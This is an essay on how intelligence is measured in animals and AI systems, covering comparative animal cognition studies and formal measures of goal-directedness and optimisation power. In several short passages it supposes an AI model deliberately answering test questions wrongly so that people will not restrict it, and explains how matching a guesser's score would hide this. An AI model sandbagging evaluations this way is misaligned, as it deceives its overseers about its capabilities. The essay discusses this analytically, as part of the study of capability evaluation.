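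The first replies to Macphail's hypothesis were mostly hostile. The neuroscientists Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Opinion has since moved some way towards his view. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, report that almost all the papers in a collection on his claim agree that vertebrates don't differ in kind. Most still hold that species differ in degree, for instance in how fast they learn. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species. *Arthropod Intelligence?* gives a counterexample to Macphail's claim, which is that monkeys and apes learn sorting problems faster when attending to a single feature helps, while pigeons don't.

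### How many chances each species gets

Research on pigeons shows how well systematic variation can work and what it leaves undecided. In a matching task, the bird sees a sample, such as a circle, and must peck whichever of two other shapes is the same. It could memorize the right response to each display, so the researcher then runs a *transfer test* with stimuli the bird has never seen. Only a bird that has learned something like "choose the one that matches" should do well immediately.

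Monkeys pass this test readily, and for a long time pigeons seemed to fail it. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, trace the failure to two details of the training. Pigeons transfer if they train with three stimuli instead of two and must peck the sample 20 times before the choices appear, which presumably makes them treat the sample as a separate object. The third stimulus raises the number of possible displays to memorize from four to 12. Under these conditions, the pigeons' scores are indistinguishable from the monkeys'.

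Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ in degree, in how much a researcher has to adjust the conditions. Monkeys transfer after training with one response to the sample and two stimuli. Suppose a tester combines one or 20 responses with two or three stimuli, making four conditions. Pigeons do well in one of them. If monkeys do well in all four, which seems likely, the two species tie on their best condition, but the monkeys' average across conditions is four times as high. Macphail's question is about the best condition. The average is more relevant to how an animal will cope with whatever it happens to meet, but it depends on which conditions are tested, and conditions chosen by people may well suit monkeys better than pigeons.

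### A fish against three primates

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, instead based their test on how a fish feeds. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites and mucus off larger fish, called "clients". Clients that live nearby will wait, but those passing through leave if the cleaner doesn't serve them first, so a cleaner that starts with the visitor can eat from both.

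In the experiment, two plates with identical food represented the two clients. An animal that ate from the "visitor" plate first could then eat from the "resident" plate too. If it ate from the resident plate first, the experimenter took the visitor plate away. Each animal had up to 100 trials to learn this rule, and those that learned it then faced a reversal in which the plates swapped roles.

| Group | Tested | Learned within 100 trials | Learned the reversal |
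|---|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner wrasse | 7 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 4 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 4 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 8 | 0 | 7 of 8 |

The adult fish needed a median of 45 trials. The capuchins and three of the orang-utans learned the first rule only after the researchers changed the procedure to help them, so they appear in the last column.

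The fish clearly learned this task faster, but several choices favoured them. The researchers tested the adult fish first, saw that all six had learned within 100 trials, and made that the limit for the other animals. No species could have shown much in ten trials, and more primates might have passed with a much higher limit. The apes also refused to wait five minutes between trials, so the researchers cut the gap to 90 seconds, but even then the apes hit the trays and often wouldn't take part. Apes usually do well on reversals, and Salwiczek and colleagues attribute the apes' poor results here to frustration.

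The rewards gave the primates little reason to persist. An animal that follows the rule gets 20 pieces of food in ten trials, while one that always chooses the left plate gets 15, because the visitor plate is on the left half the time. Most of the primates that failed had settled on one side. Keepers feed these animals several times a day, so five more pieces of apple or cereal may not have seemed worth the effort.

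The fish may also have had a different goal. When the removed plate came back, they touched it the way they touch real clients to make them stay. If a cleaner treats the plate as a client, losing it is a social failure as well as a loss of food. Juveniles have nearly the same senses and body as adults but rarely meet a visitor and a resident at once, so the comparison with them supports an explanation based on experience. Brain maturation could also explain the difference.

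The adults' skill is still real, but a cleaner's success on this task doesn't predict its success elsewhere. *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* reports that the species did badly on tests of working memory, although it has passed many others, including a version of the mirror test. Whether the wrasse outscores a chimpanzee therefore depends on how many of the tests resemble a cleaning station.

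### Larger comparisons

A battery of many tasks should depend less on the quirks of any one task. The best known is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2007. They gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden food or comparing quantities. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or learning by watching, the children got about 74% right and the apes roughly a third.

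The children's large advantage on social tasks fits the view that humans have special skills for learning from one another. But a human always did the pointing, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Schubiger and colleagues list several reasons to think this matters. Orang-utans with more experience of people solve more problems, and chimpanzees are better at using a person's behaviour to find food when the person is competing for it than when the person is trying to help. In the physical part of the battery, bolder chimpanzees and orang-utans scored higher than shy ones. In a separate study, researchers retested some of their own chimpanzees on 13 of the battery's tasks after two years and got broadly similar results. This shows only that the battery measures something stable, which could include shyness.

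Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) compared many more species on fewer tasks. According to *The comparative science of "self-control"*, they gave two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned that food was always in one place and then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, and then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food. Species with larger brains, in absolute terms, did better.

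Later studies of the cylinder task weakened the link with brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds match apes despite having much smaller brains, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports similar success in a small songbird. Parrots do poorly on the task, even though they are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the task is at fault. Not bumping into a transparent wall and waiting for a better reward may be different abilities, though researchers have called both "self-control".

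The result of the moved-food test depends on the baseline for chance. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed MacLean's data and found that only monkeys and apes scored above 33.3%, the rate expected from guessing among three cups. But the middle cup never held food, and if an animal ignores it, chance becomes 50%. A species that chose correctly 40% of the time would score slightly above the first baseline, but by the second it would seem to be still searching the old location. The reanalysis also included only three bird species, so their failure to beat chance is weak evidence about birds in general.

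### Mirrors

In the *mark test*, an experimenter puts a spot of colour on part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it looks in the mirror and touches the spot, which many psychologists take as a sign of self-awareness.

Elephants are the standard example of animals tested with the wrong equipment. In a study from the 1980s, two Asian elephants failed the mirror mark test, although they could use a mirror to find food. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three others a larger mirror, 2.5 metres square, which they could approach and touch. The earlier mirror had been out of reach. According to *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, one of the three touched the mark. The other two behaved as if inspecting themselves but did not touch the mark.

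The size of the mirror may have decided the result, and people often cite this as proof that it did. But the second study used different elephants as well as a bigger, more accessible mirror, and two of its three animals still didn't pass. Bitterman's method would require testing the same elephants with both mirrors, and then varying the distance separately from the size.

An animal may also recognize itself in a mirror but not care about a spot of paint. Rhesus macaques usually fail the mark test, but *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* describes monkeys that used a mirror to examine surgical implants on their heads, which presumably interested them more than a dot would. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in rural Kenya in which only two of 82 children passed or even paid attention to the mark. Nobody concludes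 that the other 80 lacked self-awareness, since indifference or unfamiliarity could explain their failures too.

A good control can separate indifference from lack of recognition. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, ran 135 mark tests on 51 wild baboons, using a laser pointer to make the mark. The baboons often responded when the dot fell on a part of the body they could see directly, so they did care about it, but they gave no convincing sign of recognizing themselves when they could see it only in the mirror. This control makes their failure much better evidence of a lack of visual self-recognition. The test still reveals little about an animal that knows itself mainly by smell. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, used no mirrors. Their elephants had to hand over a stick attached to the mat they were standing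 on, and they stepped off the mat more often when their weight was in the way.

### Is there a general factor in animals?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarize this tendency with a single number, the *general factor* or *g*, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores across a set of tests. If animals had a general factor too, the choice of tasks might matter less, because any reasonable set would give a similar ranking.

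Within a species, *g* means that individuals who do well on one task also do well on others. The same pattern when whole species are compared is usually written *G*.

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed evidence for general intelligence within species (*g*) and across species (*G*). The evidence within species is strongest for rodents and dogs. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since reported *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*. Results for other species conflict. Some primate studies find *g* and others don't, and *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish* (Aellen and colleagues, 2021) reports on the cleaner wrasse. Across primate species, *G* rises from lemurs to great apes and increases with brain size.

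Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, are more sceptical. They argue that the usual statistical method can produce spurious general factors, and that the correlations between tasks in animals are weak on average. A little arithmetic shows how a weak correlation can look impressive. If every pair among k tasks has the same positive correlation r, the share of the variation that the first factor explains is

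(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 36%, which is close to the human figure. But five unrelated tasks would already give 20%, and chance differences in a small sample would push that higher. The percentage also means little without the number of tasks, because adding five more tasks with the same correlations lowers it from 36% to 28% for the same animals.

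A real correlation between tasks can also come from something other than intelligence. Suppose each animal's score on a task is the sum of its eagerness for food, which is the same on every task, and a skill unrelated to its skills on the other tasks. If skill has four times the variance of eagerness, every pair of tasks has a correlation of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the five-task battery again yields a "general factor" of 36%. Here the factor is eagerness for food, but boldness could produce the same result. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* makes the related point that if every task in the battery involves learning which cue goes with food, the factor may measure that one skill.

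A general factor could show that the same animals do well at different problems, but it would show little about whether their ability depends on the goal, because nearly all the problems use food as the reward. To find out, researchers would have to set the same problems for different rewards, such as food, escape and company, and check whether the animals' ranking stays the same. They would also have to separate each animal's ability from how much it wants each reward, which is Bitterman's problem again.

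A further limit, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, is that *g* describes a population and not how general any individual's abilities are. If every pigeon found its way home perfectly, there would be no differences in navigation to correlate with other abilities, so navigation would contribute nothing to *g*. The factor can therefore miss what a species does best. Because species differ in navigation, *G* could in principle include it, but only if the test battery does. Gamez expects that adding each species' specialities would produce an ad hoc collection of tests in which every animal does well on its own part.

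### Checking the scores against something else

Gamez's deeper objection to animal tests is that nobody can tell when they have gone wrong. If an IQ test gave a low score to someone who had published groundbreaking physics, people would blame the test, but octopuses and bees have no achievements of this kind to check a test against. He argues that mating success can't be used instead, because it isn't correlated with intelligence even in humans. An animal test may therefore measure only the ability to do that test.

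A transfer test checks whether an ability extends beyond its training. If a pigeon trained to match shapes can also match colours, for example, it has learned more than how to respond to the original displays. But the test can't show whether matching should count as intelligence, or how much weight it should have compared with navigation.

Innovation rates come closer to measuring a real achievement. For each species, researchers count published reports of wild animals doing something new, such as eating an unfamiliar food or using a tool. Reader, Hager and Laland did this for primates in 2011, adjusting for how much each species had been studied. Species with many reports of innovation also tended to do well in laboratory tests of learning. Since the field reports didn't come from those tests, the agreement is some evidence that both reflect a common ability. The method works for species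 rather than individuals, though, and it favours animals whose innovations people can see and recognize as new. High rates may also reflect need, because a hungry animal has more reason to try a strange fruit.

Other researchers have turned to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction. *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* tested 198 wild mouse lemurs for problem-solving, spatial memory, inhibitory control and causal understanding, and *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a link in another species. However, *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that in one wild bird species, individuals with higher general scores raised fewer chicks to fledging. The researchers treated this as a discovery about the possible disadvantages of cognition rather than as evidence against the test. That is reasonable,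 but it means that fitness isn't validating the test as school results did for Binet, because a criterion for validity has to be able to count against the test.

Tests of working dogs come closest to meeting Gamez's demand. *Enhanced Selection of Assistance and Explosive Detection Dogs Using Cognitive Measures* describes a battery of 25 problem-solving tasks given to dogs in training for these two jobs. The testers didn't know how each dog's training had turned out, and the trainers didn't know the test results, so neither could influence the other. Failing to predict which dogs qualified would count against the battery, at least as a way of choosing working dogs. But people chose the jobs and decided what counts as doing them well, so a dog that fails to qualify because it would rather chase squirrels may still be doing well at its own goal.

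## Whose goal the score uses

A detection dog that would rather chase squirrels gets a low score because the tester has *imposed* the goal of finding explosives. The tester could instead score the dog on the goal it *holds*, but a dog can't report its goals. A common substitute is to watch the dog and *attribute* to it the goal that best explains its behaviour. The same behaviour could then get a low score under the imposed goal and a high one under the attributed goal.

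### Marked down for wanting something else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *paperclip maximiser* is an imaginary, extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a tester compares it with a mediocre machine on 100 office products and scores each product from 0 to 100. The maximiser gets 100 for paperclips and 0 for everything else, including staples, so it averages 1. The mediocre machine gets 20 for every product, so it averages 20. A business that wants office supplies should buy the mediocre machine. But the scores don't show that the maximiser is bad at making staples, because it had no reason to make any.

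The tester could give the paperclip maximiser a reason to make staples, such as a kilogram of wire for every box. It would then probably make excellent staples, if it believed the offer. Dog treats and Legg and Hutter's rewards work the same way, and they show what an agent can do only if the agent wants them. But the tester would already have to know that the machine wanted paperclips to choose wire as the reward. Some researchers would instead score how well an agent achieves aims that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring energy.

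An AI model could also answer wrongly on purpose, perhaps because it expected people to restrict it if it did well. Suppose it knows the answers to all 50 questions on a true-or-false test. If it gets every one wrong, the tester should be suspicious, because a guesser would do that about once in a quadrillion tests. If it gets 25 wrong, its score looks like that of a guesser who doesn't know the answers.

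Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, even a highly intelligent system could score zero on a goal the tester imposes. The thesis has some exceptions. A system that wants to stop existing as soon as possible won't have time to do much, and a very impatient one won't invest in tools. The thesis also concerns only which systems are possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals evolution or AI training will tend to produce.

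The orthogonality thesis assumes that someone could change a system's goal without changing its intelligence. This is easy to imagine for a program that keeps its goal in a separate file. It's much harder to imagine for a mouse, whose brain probably doesn't store its goals separately, so changing what the mouse wants might also change how well it learns or plans.

### Looking for the goal inside

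A system's own goal should presumably correspond to something inside it. Gamez describes a human goal as a state of the world that a person imagines and associates with a positive emotion. Most AI systems have nothing like this, and their "goal" is often a variable that stops a loop when the environment reaches a certain state. Gamez adds that a computer processes a variable named "reward" no differently from one named "punishment".

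He is right about the names, but the variables can play different roles. If a program repeats actions that raise one number and abandons actions that raise another, the first number works as a reward whatever the programmer called it. Finding something with that role in a large neural network is much harder, because nobody explicitly programmed a goal into it.

Researchers have therefore tried training a second program, a *probe*, to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a method by Xu and Rivera that trains a probe on networks that learned from frequent feedback and networks that learned from sparse feedback, and counts the latter as goal-directed. The probe's classification of a new network thus depends on someone's earlier judgement about which examples were goal-directed.

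*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with behavioural tests in which the environment changes or the agent has several goals at once. Combining them seems better than using either alone, since a probe can support or undermine an explanation that fits the behaviour. But someone still has to suggest which goal to look for.

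### One policy with several explanations

Any behaviour maximises some *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. One such function gives 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. Even a rock gets the maximum score this way, so a tester who may attribute any goal can give every system the maximum score.

Real agents make mistakes, so a tester looking for a sensible goal has to allow for some irrationality. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why behaviour alone can't separate the goal from the irrationality. The paper divides an agent into a *reward function*, which describes what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

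Suppose Ana takes an umbrella whenever it rains, except on Mondays, and leaves it at home when it's dry. Here are four explanations of her policy.

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To stay dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly | Sensibly, but she forgets on Mondays |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 point for each thing she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always picks the action with the most points |
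| Perfect minimiser | −1 point for each thing she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always picks the action with the fewest points |
| Goal-less rule | Nothing, since every action gets 0 | She follows a fixed list of what to do in each kind of weather |

These explanations all predict the same behaviour. Watching Ana for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy. If we score Ana on how well she gets what she wants, she does perfectly under the second explanation, as badly as possible under the third, and can't be scored under the fourth.

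Most people would reject the last three explanations as contrived, citing Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language.

1. Any explanation of Ana's policy contains the policy. Running the planner on the reward function produces it, and the instruction to do so is short. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
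2. Anyone who has the policy can build each contrived explanation from it with a few more instructions, such as "give 1 point to whatever the policy does". So none of the contrived explanations is much longer than the policy.

Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is 1,000 bits long and each of these conversions adds at most 10 bits. Then every explanation is at least 990 bits long, and the contrived ones are at most 1,010. The ordinary explanation can therefore be at most 20 bits shorter than the contrived ones.

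The same method produces an opposite explanation of nearly the same length as the ordinary one. This explanation reverses everything Ana wants, so that she wants to get wet. It also reverses her planner, so that she picks what a sensible but forgetful person would pick if they wanted the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour stays the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove something a little weaker than their title suggests. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, as is usual in this kind of work, an explanation that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. The proof leaves open whether the ordinary explanation is that much shorter than the contrived ones. They conjecture that it is much longer, since it has to specify exactly how biased the person is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for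 goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's shopping would have to include details like this.

People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that the ordinary explanation contains information that isn't in the policy. I find the conjecture plausible for people but less obvious for simple systems. The goal "win at chess" plus a standard search method may well be shorter than a list of a chess program's moves in every position.

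The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the conversions to be short.

They conclude that inferring goals requires *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. People agree fairly often about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of them. For instance, most of us assume that other people would rather be dry than wet. It's less clear what to assume about an octopus or an AI model.

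### Goals as a way of predicting

Sutton borrowed this idea from Dennett, who does not look for a goal hidden behind the behaviour. Dennett distinguishes the *physical stance*, in which we predict a system from its construction and the laws of physics, from the *intentional stance*, in which we predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Sutton's thermostat example, from Matuschak's notes, the resident takes the intentional stance and the repairer takes the physical one.

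In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's distinction into a calculation. They point out that "it wants to reach the ground" explains a falling stone poorly, because it doesn't predict the shape of the stone's path, while Newton's laws do. A goal is a better explanation for the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Although the network only reacts to the board, a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

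Orseau and colleagues tested the idea with a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* explanation was a lookup table that gave the triangle's next move based on its last move and what was in front of it. An *agent* explanation was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both allowed for errors. They gave the two types of explanation equal prior probability, averaged over all the lookup tables and all the balloons, and calculated how well each type predicted the path. In the results below, a lower number means a better prediction, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring type by about 2.7.

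| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The clumsy triangle took 66 steps to reach its balloon, and the odds that it is an agent are nearly 100,000 to 1. The odds are only about 940 to 1 for the triangle that went straight there, presumably because a shorter, easier route provides less evidence. These odds measure how confident an observer should be that a system has a goal, not how intelligently the system pursues it.

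Restricting the candidate goals to four balloons excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived explanations, such as "do exactly what the triangle did", but it also affects the verdicts. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, and "avoid walls" wasn't among the candidate goals. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation scored 64.5, while the agent explanation scored 30.3 if agents could change goals and 92.1 if they couldn't. The triangle's classification therefore depended on which of these assumptions was chosen before it moved.

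Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every computable device and goal instead of a short list, with simpler ones getting a higher prior probability. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding a program that computes what the agent would do, and the extra length of that program limits how strongly the evidence can favour the agent. If the prior also penalises slow computation, everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest penalising agents too. They are open about these problems, and call their definition of agency "relative" in the paper's subtitle.

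### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, rather than the probability that it is an agent. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right. It sees the cheese and goes towards it with probability 0.8. To predict the mouse, the observer needs a model of how a cheese-seeker behaves at every level of competence. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that gets the cheese a given proportion of the time, so the model assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. The observer picks whichever level predicts the mouse best and compares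 the prediction with a coin toss. For one choice between two options, if the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability q, this comes to

MEG = ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

When q is 0.8, the result is 0.69 − 0.50, or 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0.

The formula gives the same result for q and 1 − q, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. On a true-or-false test, a model that gets every question wrong would be as goal-directed with respect to the right answers as one that gets them all right. That seems correct to me, but it means that MEG gives a perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser the same score. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign for worse-than-random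 performance would fix this. Adding the sign amounts to assuming that systems don't aim to fail, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The observer must still choose which variables the utility functions can refer to. If they can refer to the system's own actions, every policy that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards exactly what the system does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would therefore be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's actions from the variables, and suggest penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. But an observer who leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends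 on may get a misleadingly low score.

Even with suitable variables, the search may find the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area, which the researchers enlarged from one square to four. As the task became easier, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When the goal was treated as unknown, the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area and so appeared to be aiming only for those squares.

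Rajcic and Søgaard think this sort of problem is unavoidable. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. They also imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every route is equally good. MEG gives a hungry mouse and an indifferent one the same score there, 0, since a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. If a second mouse is competing for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation can quickly become impractical. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

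Some of these cases are less serious than they look. A tester can put cheese in the empty grid to find out whether the mouse wants it, or try cream cheese to find out whether any cheese will do. These tests won't distinguish every possible goal, but they can distinguish the ones that matter to the tester. The word "objective" also exaggerates the disagreement, since MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the *evidence* that a set of variables provides about a policy. Once someone has fixed the variables, the candidate goals and the environment, the score is as definite as any other. But changing the environment can change the score a lot. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a difference in their first move leads them to different parts of a grid.

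MEG isn't an intelligence metric either, because a system can be almost as goal-directed as possible without being intelligent. A working weather vane, for example, is easy to predict if we assume its goal is to face into the wind, so it would get nearly the maximum score for that goal.

### What a system could do if it tried

Another way to deal with the paperclip maximiser is to ask how well it would make staples if it tried. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have similarly proposed that an AI model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses, and "if it tried" separates a model that can't answer from one that won't. The tester needs to find out only what the system would do if it temporarily had a different goal, not what its usual goal is.

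Trying is a familiar idea when applied to a person, but a language model might do a task after one wording of the instructions and not after another, and it isn't obvious which wording made it try. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) leaves trying out of its definition and counts a capability as present if the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. This is much easier to test, but the tester has to choose the prompts. A model that deliberately answers wrongly under all the chosen prompts lacks the capability by this definition, even if it contains the information needed to answer correctly.

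*The Master Key Hypothesis* then distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model needs training to acquire. The distinction is useful because almost any model could succeed after enough training. But some cases are hard to classify. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a person with a pathological fear of red sweets could easily take one if they chose to, but the fear prevents them from choosing to. Similarly, a model may refuse a task under every prompt and then do it perfectly after a little training. The training seems too brief to have taught it the task, so it probably removed an obstacle to trying. The longer the training, the harder it is to tell whether it removed an obstacle or taught the task.

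Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. For a block 8 centimetres high, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres with one measurement and 0.2 with the average of 16, so a model that measured each block many times could do well.

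To find out what each model could do, the researchers gave it the measuring job by itself and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the average height the model achieves, R₀ is the height from choosing blocks at random, and R_c is the height it would reach with full use of its abilities. If these are 16, 15 and 17 centimetres, the model scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

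Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as an unwillingness to use a capability. The models could also have been unable to recognize when a larger task requires a skill, and many people would count recognizing this as part of intelligence.

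The method also assumes that a model tries when it has only one thing to do. If it takes too few measurements on these single tasks too, the researchers underestimate its ability, and it can score 1 while making little effort on any task. The same applies to a model that deliberately underperforms on every test. The tester therefore still has to determine whether the system is trying, but only on simpler tasks.

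### When the system chooses the goal

Scoring a system on its own goals would be fairer to the paperclip maximiser, but any system could then raise its score by adopting easy goals. Gamez imagines an environment that switches at random between two states, 0 and 1. An agent gives itself a goal for every possible pattern over the next 1,000 steps. One of those patterns must occur, so the agent is certain to achieve a goal without doing anything. If achieving goals brings rewards, the agent gets a high score.

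This particular agent is easy to catch, because it fails at all but one of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ goals. A metric can also subtract a baseline, the success that would have occurred if the agent had done nothing. The random pattern would have occurred anyway, so the agent gets no credit for it, just as MEG gives 0 for anything a system can't affect. But the agent could learn to operate a light switch and adopt the single goal of keeping the light on. It would then succeed completely through its own actions. To score it below a struggling physicist, the tester has to decide that some goals are harder or more valuable than others, so the score again depends on the tester's judgement.

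Gamez notes that intelligent people often make things difficult for themselves by aiming for important publications or breakthroughs, and may get fewer rewards than people who want to drink beer and watch Netflix. Choosing a hard problem can itself be a sign of intelligence, but a score based only on success would penalize it.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the usual definitions of intelligence start with a finished agent that already has a boundary and a goal, and so leave out the process that produced them. A baby's wants, its ability to recognize words, and its sense of itself as separate from other people develop together, rather than the baby starting with the goal of speaking a language and then looking for the best way to achieve it. Weinbaum and Veitas call this kind of process *open-ended intelligence*, and think general intelligence begins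 with forming problems, well before solving them.

They also argue that nobody can avoid choosing a goal by inventing a universal one that includes all the others, because any sequence of actions that served some of those goals would harm others. This is a good argument against an agent that pursues every goal at once, but not against a system that can pursue whichever goal it has at the time. A driver who can go north or south doesn't have to do both on the same trip.

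The part about forming problems is harder to answer, because a test that sets the problems gives no credit for finding them. James Watt's best-known contribution to the steam engine began when he noticed how much heat the existing design wasted. Weinbaum and Veitas don't offer a way to score problem-finding, and they accept that giving up assumptions makes the concept harder to formalise. A tester could leave a child, a crow or an AI model in a workshop without instructions and record which problems each one found. But most of those problems would be trivial, like the light switch, and someone would have to judge which were worth finding.

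## Scoring a system against one goal

Suppose the tester has settled on a single goal, which ranks every possible outcome from best to worst. The ranking shows which of two systems brought about the better outcome, but not by how much, or whether either of them beat chance. Turning the ranking into a number requires more choices.

### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed such a number in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. The tester counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. A small share means that the system hit a small target. *Optimisation power* expresses this share in bits:

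optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Each extra bit halves the target, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

Suppose a system sets ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings, and reaches the fourth-best one. The table shows three ways to score this result.

| How the tester scores it | At least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
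| All 1,024 settings count equally | 4 of 1,024 | 8 bits |
| The 1,020 worse settings form 60 groups, and each group counts as one outcome | 4 of 64 | 4 bits |
| As in the first row, but with the ranking reversed | 1,021 of 1,024 | 0.004 bits |

The second row changes only how the tester counts outcomes. The score halves because each group gets the same weight as a single setting. If each group of 17 kept a weight of 17, the score would stay at 8 bits. The third row changes only the goal, and the score falls almost to zero even though the switches are in the same position.

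The goal has to rank outcomes. In evolution, one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. "At least as good" has no clear meaning in such a loop, and Yudkowsky says we can't interpret a process as optimising while it is going round the loop.

The score depends on which outcomes are counted as possible, and few real problems have a list as obvious as the settings of ten switches. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a car, so the Corolla's designers score an enormous number of bits if every arrangement counts. They score far fewer if the only alternatives are other running vehicles, and fewer still if they are Corollas with the air conditioner's parts in a different order.

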